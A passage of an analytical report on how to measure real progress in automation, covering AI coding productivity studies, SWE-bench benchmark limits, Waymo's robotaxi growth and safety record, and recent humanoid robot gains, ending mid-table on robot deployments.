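Company records let researchers measure productivity without relying on self-reports or forbidding anyone to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The study counts merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts into its software, for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

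The number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Part of that rise may have causes other than AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use, but the estimates vary widely.

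People given a target can meet it without doing more useful work, for instance by splitting one change into three. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and developers added new features and bug fixes faster than routine maintenance.

Code review changed much more. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%. Acceptance therefore became weaker evidence of quality while the number of accepted changes was rising. But developers did not later undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. These data would not show slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain.

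Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold to about $19, which is still far less than the cost of an engineer's time. The doubling may therefore partly reflect the company buying much more AI, rather than only progress in the models.

### From lines of code to released software

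An accepted change is still a step toward finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They tracked each stage of the work up to a release, which is a finished version for others to use. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person from the same week one year earlier. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes.

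| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | 1.3 times |

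The headline comparison of 180% more commits against 30% more releases slightly exaggerates the gap, because the release figure includes nothing for agents working alone, which can't publish releases. Without those agents, the comparison is about 145% against 30%, still a large difference. The 20% figure for releases also depends heavily on Claude Code, whose users published 29% more releases, while the estimates for the two other tools were close to zero.

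Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks: more code is of limited use if people can't review, test and release it any faster. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-assisted output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights, which are an assumption here for illustration, output would be

Y = (½ · A⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

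where A is the amount of code and H the human effort at the next stage. Both start at 1. If A doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by 21%. If A grows tenfold, Y rises by 26%, and no amount of code can raise it any further. Exponential growth in code would therefore produce finished software that soon levels off, unless AI also takes over the human stages. There are signs that it has begun to. Agents working alone raised the number of pull requests by more than the number of commits, because they can prepare an entire pull request themselves.

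Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Since mid-2025, developers have published more new apps overall, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release has not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. We can't conclude from the data that the extra code is worthless, because they leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, such as the products of the company He and colleagues studied.

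### Gains that scores and sales miss

Benchmarks can also hide progress, most obviously when scores approach their ceiling. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. If nobody could honestly solve the 82 problems that OpenAI found to be flawed, the other 418 would set a ceiling of 83.6%, and the best model's failures on sound problems would have fallen from about 43 to 13, a cut of more than two-thirds. But the six-point rise amounts to 30 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 that were almost impossible without inside knowledge. We therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the rise reflects a big improvement or mostly memory.

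A pass-or-fail score also misses improvement in the attempts that fail. METR's maintainers accepted barely more fixes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the older model's failures had not passed the tests, while more of the newer model's failures worked and had only stylistic faults that a developer could repair in minutes.

Real use can lag behind ability because people need time to adapt. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers produced 1.5 times as many pull requests three months after they started using AI, and twice as many after nine months. If practice explains this growth, output would keep rising for a while even if nobody released a better model. Demirer and colleagues favor better models over practice as the explanation, because the increase in commits among the first users of Claude Code held steady for months and then jumped when Claude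 Opus 4.5 came out. He and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations in their own data, where a made-up release date showed as large an effect as the real ones.

Organizations adapt more slowly than individuals. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice that companies form smaller teams and move people to the later stages, where work now piles up. If they do, the number of releases could rise even if the models don't change.

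Some evidence suggests large gains among people who have adapted. Epoch AI examined 7,524 accepted pull requests in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from April 2025 to June 2026. A small but growing share of contributors' working days produced changes that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. These figures are estimates by three AI models for a team with unusually good access to AI, so they suggest what is possible but are weak evidence about the average programmer.

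### Five checks

The failures above suggest what to ask when someone presents a rising score as a rise in usefulness:

- Were the tasks new to the system? Privately written tasks are safest, and for a robot the equivalent is a home it has never entered.
- Did the harness and the budget stay the same? CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, documents one setup for testing models from GPT-4o onwards, although a constant setup can't repair broken tasks.
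- Did the system work without human help? If people stepped in, the result should include how often and for how long.
- Did the people who would use the result judge it? They should also judge human work without knowing which is which, as METR's maintainers did.
- Does the measure count finished work? Releases that people use are better evidence than pull requests, and pull requests are better than lines of code.

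None of the main studies passes all five:

| Evidence | New tasks | Same harness and budget | No human help | Users judge | Finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | mostly | harness only | yes | no | no |
| METR's maintainer reviews | no | harness only | yes | yes | no |
| He and colleagues | yes | no | no | partly | partly |
| Demirer and colleagues | yes | no | no | partly, through app use | yes |

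A company could apply all five on a small scale. Every quarter it could give the latest agent 100 new jobs from its backlog, with the same tools and spending limit each time and no help from staff. The people who requested each job would decide whether to use the result. With 100 jobs a quarter and a success rate around 50%, the rate would have to change by about 14 percentage points between two quarters before the company could be reasonably sure the difference wasn't luck.

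## Self-driving cars: from prize races to paid rides

Driverless cars have a longer public record than any other autonomous system, and that record begins with a jump as steep as the recent one in AI agents. In March 2004 DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a 150-mile route through the Mojave Desert. None finished, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered 7.3 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a new 132-mile course, and 22 of the 23 finalists went farther than the best vehicle of 2004. Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours, averaging 19 mph.

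The best distance had grown 18-fold in 19 months, doubling about every four and a half months, close to the pace of METR's time horizon since 2024. Five more years at that pace would have produced a vehicle that could drive 1.3 million miles before failing. (American drivers have a police-reported crash about every 480,000 miles, based on national figures in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).) But when Google revealed its self-driving project in October 2010, five years after the race, its test cars had driven only about 1,000 miles without human intervention.

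Two races can't establish a trend, and distance was a poor measure of ability. The 2005 finishers completed the course, so nobody knows how much farther they could have gone, while in 2004 one bad patch of ground could end a run. The desert races also left out most of what makes driving hard. DARPA's third race, in November 2007, added traffic. Eleven vehicles had to obey the rules of the road among other cars on a closed air force base, and six finished. In under four years, the best vehicles went from getting stuck in the desert to driving in traffic, though without pedestrians, cyclists or bad weather.

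### Eight forecasts and what became of them

Between 2012 and 2019, many people in the industry gave dates for driverless cars. The table scores eight well-known forecasts.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | ordinary people can use self-driving cars within five years | three years late, and only around Phoenix |
| 2013 | Nissan | several affordable self-driving models by 2020 | none in 2020 |
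| 2014 | IHS Automotive, analysts | about 230,000 self-driving cars sold in 2025 | far fewer |
| 2016 | Ford | large numbers of cars without steering wheels in ride services by 2021 | none; Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | almost all still had human drivers |
| 2017 | General Motors | a large robotaxi service in big cities in 2019 | first public driverless rides in 2022; GM gave up the service in 2024 |
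| 2018 | Waymo | up to 20,000 new cars by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day | about 10,000 trips a week in 2023 |
| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | none; first paid rides in 2025, with an employee in the car |

All eight forecasts were too early. Brin's came closest, since Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020. Waymo's own forecast is the most useful because the company went on to build the service. It forecast a million trips a day, or seven million a week, and in March 2026 it was providing half a million a week.

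People remember these forecasts because they failed, so a record of zero out of eight doesn't show how often such forecasts come true. Other forecasters were more careful. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in March 2016 that the wait might be three years or thirty, depending on the place. That has held up well, but the range was too wide to be much help to a carmaker planning a factory.

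### Why rare events set the schedule

The best explanation for the delay takes only a little arithmetic. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are at least as safe as people. Under the constant-failure-rate model, a car with a chance r of a fatal crash per mile has a chance of about e^(−rn) of driving n miles without one. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than r, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

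n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from the study that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show they are as safe. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

The requirement is 275 million miles only if no one dies. One death raises it to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 580 million. Even a car that is twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of covering the first 275 million miles without a death. It would need almost two billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that it is safer than human drivers.

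Injury rates can be tested much sooner than death rates. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so 0.8 million miles without one would be enough. Getting from 0.8 million to the 275 million miles needed for deaths takes more than eight doublings, so a company that doubles its total mileage every year will have good evidence about injuries more than eight years before it has good evidence about deaths.

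Rare situations slow down engineering as well as proof. In 2016 Paddock told Automotive Fleet that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. If an odd arrangement of cones and barriers turns up once per million miles, even the leading developer would have met it only about once. Waymo now drives roughly 50 million miles a quarter and would meet it about four times a week. Engineers can also simulate strange situations, but only ones that someone has thought of.

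Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't prove safety before the cars went on sale. Waymo instead started carrying passengers on weaker evidence, and those trips supplied the miles. By the end of June 2026, ten years after the report, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, by Waymo's count, almost exactly RAND's threshold. This doesn't settle the question of deaths, because at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car (a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco in 2025), and RAND counts deaths regardless of fault. The software has also changed. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, announced a new vehicle with the sixth generation of Waymo's system, and miles driven by the fifth are only partial evidence about it.

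Each new city adds work. Before Waymo opens in Germany, it has to map the streets and test with specialist drivers at the wheel (AFP, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). Claims Journal (2026) reports that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping to paid rides in a few months, but takes much longer where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis.

The cars also still need human help. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzes data that Waymo files with California's regulator. In the third quarter of 2026, remote staff gave help to stopped cars 161,824 times, or about once every 205 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so doubling the miles would double the amount of remote help needed.

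All this is expensive. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on $372 million of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's results separately.

### Paid rides since 2023

Once the service worked, it grew fast. The table combines figures from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, Quartz, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. The last row comes from InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*.

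| Date | Waymo rides per week | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 5 months |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 3 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 6 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months |
| November 2026 | over 500,000 | unknown |

From May 2023 to March 2026, rides grew 50-fold, doubling every six months on average, but growth slowed over that period. eWeek extrapolated from the 25-fold growth in the two years to April 2025 and expected a million rides a week by early 2026, twice the actual number.

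In February 2026 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, predicted more than a million paid rides a week by the end of the year and called it "an inflection point". On 2 December the latest public figure was still the one from earlier in the year, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Growth may have started to slow. Waymo may have newer numbers that it hasn't published, but weekly rides seem very unlikely to double in the last weeks of December to meet the prediction.

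Waymo has to report its rides in California, so the data there are more detailed. Weekly rides reached about 330,000 in April, fell to around 288,000 in July and August, and rose to 357,000 in September. Waymo kept its cars off freeways from May to the end of July, which probably explains much of the dip. The September figure was 50% higher than a year earlier, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 20 months.

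Over the year, Hubbard's newsletter had asked whether growth was flattening and then reported that trips were falling. It also said in advance that a rebound in trips and a recovery in their average length would count against a lasting decline, and both happened. Few people who announce a plateau give readers such a clear way to check it. Even so, September was only 8% above April, so the faster growth of earlier years hasn't returned.

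### More cars or better driving?

Rides per week measure the size of a business, which can grow by adding cars that drive no better than the old ones. Waymo's recalls roughly indicate the size of its fleet, because a software recall usually covers every car. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions recalls of about 3,000 cars in December 2025 and nearly 3,900 in June 2026. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts weekly rides at 450,000 in December 2025 and the fleet at about 4,000 in November 2026.

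That works out at 150 rides per car per week in December 2025 and about 130 in mid-2026. Some of the recalled cars may not have been in service, so the small drop may not be real, but rides per car show no sign of rising. The recent growth in rides came from more cars in more places, and the number of markets rose from 10 in March to 15 in November.

Mileage is no better a measure of ability. In the third quarter, Waymo's California miles rose 18% while its rides fell 3%, and the cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of the distance. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons, including that the fleet had grown faster than demand and that cars were preparing to serve new areas.

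Crashes per mile come closer to measuring how well the cars drive. The table compares Waymo's record with that of human drivers in the same areas. Each row covers all driverless miles up to its date, but the earlier studies cover fewer cities.

| Driverless miles | Data through | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | October 2023 | 80% | |
| 56.7 million | January 2025 | | 85% |
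| 96 million | June 2025 | | 91% |
| 170.7 million | December 2025 | 82% | 92% |
| 220 million | March 2026 | 82% | 94% |
| 271.3 million | June 2026 | 82% | 95% |

The June 2025 values come from EVMagz and the last three rows from Waymo's updates. Weekly rides grew 50-fold, but the reduction in injury crashes hardly changed and does not look exponential. The crash figures are cumulative over several years, so they are slow to show recent improvement. Waymo also added new cities and freeways over the period, and holding the rate steady on harder roads is an achievement.

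The trend in serious injuries looks better, with the remaining share falling from 15% to 5% of the human rate, but the 5% figure rests on only about three crashes. Waymo said that at four million miles a week it was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days, which implies that human drivers would have had about 65 over 271 million miles. Five percent of 65 is about three. With a count that low, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 86% to 99%.

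California's regulator counts every contact as a collision, however slight. Waymo had 6.0 such collisions per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 10 in the second quarter and the lowest of the seven quarters on record. Part of the drop may come from the extra empty driving, but collisions per ride also fell by 29%. This is the best recent evidence that the driving itself improved, though it covers only one quarter.

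Growth can also make a safer fleet look more dangerous. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, yet accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year. Accidents would triple, for example, if a fleet drove four times as far while its crash rate fell by a quarter.

### How good is the safety evidence?

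Waymo employees wrote some of the studies most often cited in the company's favor, which is a reason for caution. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes two of them, by Kusano and colleagues. In the earlier study, which covered 7.1 million miles, the cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human benchmarks, but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The later study, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

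Insurance claims are harder for a company to define in its own favor. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports results from a claims study covering 25.3 million miles, in which self-driving cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with people driving new cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so better brakes and sensors in human-driven cars wouldn't close the gap.

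The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, has since done an independent study. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), it examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. Austin was the only city where Waymo's crash rate was higher. Waymo had driven only a few million miles there by mid-2025, so that result is noisier than the others, but it is a reason not to assume that a safety record in one city will hold in another.

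The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do is very strong, but the cars have handled some unusual situations badly. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some had driven past school buses with flashing red lights. In May 2026 it suspended service in Georgia and Texas after cars entered flooded streets. Its June recall followed more than a dozen drives into closed freeway work zones, by Potter's (2026) count in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

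The fix for the work zones failed. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then withdrew them from freeways in its other markets. Nobody was hurt in the construction zone, so the incident barely affects the crash statistics above, but a regulator who sees cars heading towards road workers will act before those statistics change.

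### Tesla and China

Tesla has instead gradually improved a driver-assistance system in cars people already own. The company began selling rides in Austin in June 2025 and has now launched the Cybercab, a car designed to have no driver. The Los Angeles Times reports that federal regulators opened an investigation one day after the Austin launch.

Waymo argues that Tesla's route leads to a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Waymo is hardly neutral, but the arithmetic of rare events supports part of its argument. A system that needs help every few thousand miles feels almost finished when an attentive driver is at the wheel, but it would be far worse than a human driver if left to drive alone. METR's self-driving horizon, which doubled about every 20 months, is based on Tesla's driver-assistance system, so we can infer little from it about how close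 that system is to driving unsupervised.

In China the largest service is Baidu's Apollo Go, which reported more than 250,000 driverless rides in its best week in October 2025, about as many as Waymo was giving six months earlier. The safety of Chinese services is harder to judge from outside because American crash-reporting rules don't apply there. But the ride counts do show that Waymo's success wasn't just luck, since a second company has reached a similar scale.

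### Too early, then too late

By the early 2020s, the missed dates had led to too much pessimism. In October 2022, Bloomberg Businessweek ran the headline "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere", and Ford closed its self-driving venture. The pessimists were right about much of the industry, but within seven months Waymo was providing 10,000 rides a week, and less than three years after that it was providing 500,000.

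They could easily have missed it because years of mapping, testing and negotiating with regulators look like stagnation from outside, and the first doublings of a small service don't show up on a linear chart.

The desert races were a real sign that cars would come to drive themselves. Cars now do, and several engineers from the winning teams helped build them. But the jump was almost useless for predicting when this would happen. The public got its first driverless rides 15 years after Stanford's win, in one metropolitan area, and after 21 years the service still covers only a small part of the United States.

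### Where failures cost less

The formula n = 3/r suggests that the length of this delay for software agents depends mainly on how often a failure is tolerable and how long each trial takes. If a company will accept one mistake in 100 expense reports, about 300 reports without a mistake are enough evidence, and an agent could produce them in an afternoon. If the agent is making payments that nobody can reverse and the company will accept one error in a million, it needs about three million payments without an error. For most office work, then, proving safety won't take nearly as long as it did for cars.

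Agents also spread faster than robotaxis once they work, because Waymo has to buy, equip, charge and clean every car, while another copy of an agent needs only computing power. So the slow growth of robotaxi fleets is a poor guide to how quickly a good agent could spread.

In other ways, driving was easier to automate than office work. A robotaxi does one job, on roads that follow published rules, and it can usually stop and call for help when it can't handle a situation. An office agent may face thousands of kinds of task, and 300 good expense reports are no evidence that it can negotiate a contract. Some agents' mistakes are also as hard to undo as a crash. A company that lets an agent delete records needs either a very long test or a backup. The backup is much cheaper, but Waymo has no equivalent for injuries to pedestrians.

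## Humanoid robots, 2024 to 2026: which gains carry over to work

Humanoid robots have made some of the most visible gains of the past two years. At the 2025 Spring Festival Gala, China's televised New Year show, robots from the Chinese company Unitree walked stiffly across the stage and waved handkerchiefs. In February 2026, Unitree's robots performed martial arts and backflips in time with human dancers, as the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) describes. The table gives figures for four gains.

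| Measure | Earlier value | Later value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-meter sprint, best time | about 20 s (Aug 2025) | 8.64 s (Aug 2026) | 2.3 times the speed |
| Half-marathon, winner's time | 2 h 40 min 42 s (Apr 2025) | 50 min 26 s (Apr 2026) | 3.2 times the speed |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m (Aug 2025) | 2.88 m (Aug 2026) | 3 times the height |
| Average price of a Unitree humanoid | 593,400 yuan (2023) | 166,400 yuan (2025) | 72% lower |

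The sprint and the jump took place at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, where the winning sprinter beat Usain Bolt's 9.58 seconds by almost a second. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that the half-marathon winner beat the human record of 57:20. The prices come from Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, a briefing first published by The Economist.

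The races also showed that the robots still need a lot of help. In the 2025 half-marathon, teams could change batteries or swap in a fresh robot, and some trainers physically supported their machines, CGTN (2025) reports. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the 2026 winner navigated the course on its own but crashed into a barricade near the end, and people had to help it up. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) reports that several sprinters, including the champion, hit a padded barrier after the finish. Staff put out sparks with fire extinguishers and carried almost all the runners away on stretchers.

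### What a year of sprinting would predict

On 25 August 2026 a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran the 100 meters in 8.86 seconds, an average of 11.3 meters per second. A year earlier the fastest robots had needed about 20 seconds, so speed had risen 2.26-fold. Three more such years would give

11.3 · 2.26³ ≈ 130 meters per second

or about 470 km/h. The next day another Tiangong Ultra won the final in 8.64 seconds, and the same calculation now gives 144 meters per second. An improvement of 0.22 seconds moved the forecast by 10%.

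The starting value matters even more. The 2025 winner, also a Tiangong Ultra, had an official time of 21.50 seconds but must have taken about 26.9 seconds, because the rules multiplied the times of autonomous robots by 0.8. Huanqiu's *人形机器人,更快更高更强* gives 21.5 seconds as the result after the multiplier and reports that a remote-controlled rival crossed the line first. *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing* (Yu, 2025) instead gives 21.50 seconds as the time the winner ran, and 22.08 and 24.53 seconds for its two remote-controlled rivals, but with those times the winner would have crossed the line first.

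| Time used for 2025 | What it was | Growth in speed by 2026 | Speed after three more such years |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 20 s | remote-controlled robots in the semi-finals | 2.3-fold | 144 m/s |
| 21.5 s | official winning result | 2.5-fold | 178 m/s |
| 26.9 s | actual time of the winner | 3.1-fold | 348 m/s |

The last of these robots would break the sound barrier.

A little mechanics shows why no robot will run like this. Over a full step, the upward push from the ground has to average out to the robot's weight, but the ground pushes only while a foot is down. If a step takes T seconds and the robot travels d meters while the foot is down, the average push during contact is

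push = weight · T · v/d

where v is the speed. With four steps a second and one meter of travel per contact, that is about three times the robot's weight at 11.6 meters per second and 36 times at 144. Quicker steps would reduce the push, but the legs would have to swing much faster. Air resistance, which grows with the square of speed, would be about 150 times as strong as today.

Earlier data would have misled a forecaster in the opposite direction. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in August 2025 that his company's H1 robot could reach 3.3 meters per second in 2023 and 5 in 2025 (Huanqiu, 2025). That growth of 23% a year points to a top speed of about 6.2 meters per second in 2026. But *Humanoid Chinese robots are smashing running records set by humans* (Ibrahim and Chan, 2026) reports that the phone maker Honor claimed a peak of 14.5 for its robot. The comparison is loose because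 the robots are different, but the forecast from the earlier trend was far too low, and extending the jump from 2025 to 2026 would soon give absurd speeds.

One year of growth doesn't show whether that rate is typical. That year was also the first in which teams could prepare for an existing race, and the number of teams more than doubled. Wang's forecast was better than either trend line because he knew what the motors could do, which was more useful than extrapolating from two points. Index.vn reports that he told a 2026 business forum that a humanoid could run under 10 seconds by the middle of the year, and one did so in August.

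### A cheaper robot is only part of the cost

Unitree's average price fell by 47% a year, halving about every 13 months. But an average can fall without any robot getting cheaper if small, less expensive models make up a larger share of sales. Comparing similar machines gives a slower decline. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics lab at New York University, told The Economist that the equivalent of a humanoid that cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s now costs around $50,000. On average, that is a halving about every four and a half years, though much of the drop may be recent.

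The machine also accounts for only about $20 of every $100 spent on deploying robots, and most of the rest pays for systems that protect people from it, according to an estimate by Ani Kelkar of the consultancy McKinsey (Jacobs, *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*). If those other costs stayed the same, a 72% cut in the robot's price would lower the total by only about 14%. Humanoids might need less of this protection because they weigh less than most industrial robots, but nobody has shown that yet at scale. American buyers may not get the Chinese prices, since in July 2026 US regulators announced a ban on imports of new foreign-made humanoids.

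### Why running improved before handling objects

A robot can learn to run almost entirely in simulation. Engineers build a digital copy of it, reward the copy for moving forward without falling, and let it practice by trial and error. *Introducing Helix 02* reports that Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, trained the controller for its robot's balance and movement in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. If each ran at real-world speed, one hour would give the controller about 23 years of practice. The engineers also varied the simulated conditions at random, so that the controller would still work on a real robot that differed slightly from the digital copy.

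This works for running because the simulation can leave a lot out. The robot's body is well known, and as the robotics executive Brian Machado told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything." But a towel changes shape wherever the robot touches it, and a bag of chips responds differently from a pillow.

Even a rigid object is hard to hold if the robot can't feel it. Two fingertips that squeeze a glass with force F can hold it up only if

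F ≥ weight / (2μ)

where μ is the friction between finger and glass. A glass of 300 grams needs about 3 newtons if μ is 0.5, and more than 7 if the glass is wet and μ drops to 0.2. A camera may miss the water. A person feels the glass begin to slip and tightens their grip, but robot hands are much less sensitive than human ones. Figure added touch sensors to the fingertips of its latest robot, the Figure 03, which is a start.

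A robot can also perform a dance with little sensing. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem because the routine looks superb, but the robot can't adapt it if a curb or a small child is in the way. The gala and the sprint are therefore good evidence about motors, balance and control, but weak evidence about whether a robot could clear a table.

Handling objects takes data from the real world, and there isn't much of it. Language models could learn from text that people had already put on the internet, but hardly anyone had recorded how hands move and press during housework. Robot companies now collect such data in three main ways, each with a drawback:

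- People operate robots remotely while the system records every movement. AgiBot, a Shanghai company, does this in a 3,000-square-meter "data factory" that includes a mock convenience store. The recordings fit the robot exactly, but each hour of data takes an hour of somebody's work.
- People film themselves. Figure collects video through a phone app and wearable cameras, and claims to receive about 35 minutes of it every second. Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, gives the number of weekly participants as over 86,000, so each would have to record about four hours a week. That is plausible, but video doesn't show how hard a hand presses.
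- A "world model", in effect an interactive video, simulates messy scenes. Such models struggle with situations that their own training data didn't include.

More data from a single kitchen would not prepare a robot for the next one, which has different cupboards. *π0.5* (2025), a paper from Physical Intelligence, which builds AI models for robots, called generalizing to new settings a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity.

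### Fifteen easy chores

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 tasks, such as opening doors and making a peanut butter sandwich, that he expected to push the limits of the field. An eight-year-old could easily do most of them. Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten within three and a half months, which Holson called "wild".

The robot succeeded in 52% of attempts and usually took 4 to 10 times as long as a person. It had also been trained extensively on each task. To teach it to turn a sock inside out, people guided it through 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data. Holson wrote the list, but the company ran the trials, so the test was only partly independent.

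In January 2026 he published a harder list, which includes making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg. By early September, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them. METR's two-minute horizon for making coffee also suggests that robots are still limited to short tasks.

### Figure's test in thirty homes

Later that month, Figure published the most ambitious test so far of household work in unfamiliar places. Its robot, running a model called Helix 2.5, tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes. The company counted 237 successes in 420 trials (56%). A version without Figure's pretraining on human behavior succeeded in about 9% (Levi gives 8.3%).

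The rules were strict for a company test. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes them in detail:

- To tidy a room, the robot had to put all of 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy.
- It had three minutes to fold each towel so that the corners met within an inch.
- A partly finished task counted as a failure, and so did any trial in which a person stepped in for safety.
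- Figure had collected no data in the homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot.

Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* points out that the robot had practiced these three tasks elsewhere. The test therefore shows that it could use known skills in new homes, but not that it could do a chore it had never learned.

A robot that completes a whole task in 56% of trials can have a much higher success rate on each part. If the robot tidied all 14 toys in 56% of trials and was equally likely to succeed with each toy, it handled each one correctly about 96% of the time. At that rate, it would finish less than a third of rooms with 28 toys. That is why Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes the gap to dependable housework as substantial, and Figure itself says that general humanoid robotics is not solved.

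Figure tested both models under the same conditions to find out what the human data added, so the sixfold rise from 9% to 56% does not measure improvement over time and gives no growth rate. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the human data. The weaker model started from random numbers, whereas Figure's previous system, Helix 02, started from an AI model that already understood images and text. A version of Helix 2.5 with that kind of start would have been a stronger baseline.

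Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has independently reviewed the results. Figure chose the homes, the three tasks and the time limits. An outside team could repeat the test in homes it chose itself, and add a few chores that Figure is told about only that morning. Until then, the test is good evidence that human video helps robots generalize, but only fair evidence for the exact success rate.

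### What the deployments prove

A deployment is better evidence of useful work than a demonstration, but only if we know what the robot did and how often people helped. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event, apparently with people controlling them remotely. The event showed that the hardware could do the job but gave little evidence of what the software could do.

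The table lists some of the main reports of robots at work.

| Robot and place | Reported work | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW, South Carolina, 2025 | over 90,000 metal parts moved in about 1,250 hours | BMW |
| Figure robots with Helix 02 | 200 hours of autonomous logistics work | Figure |
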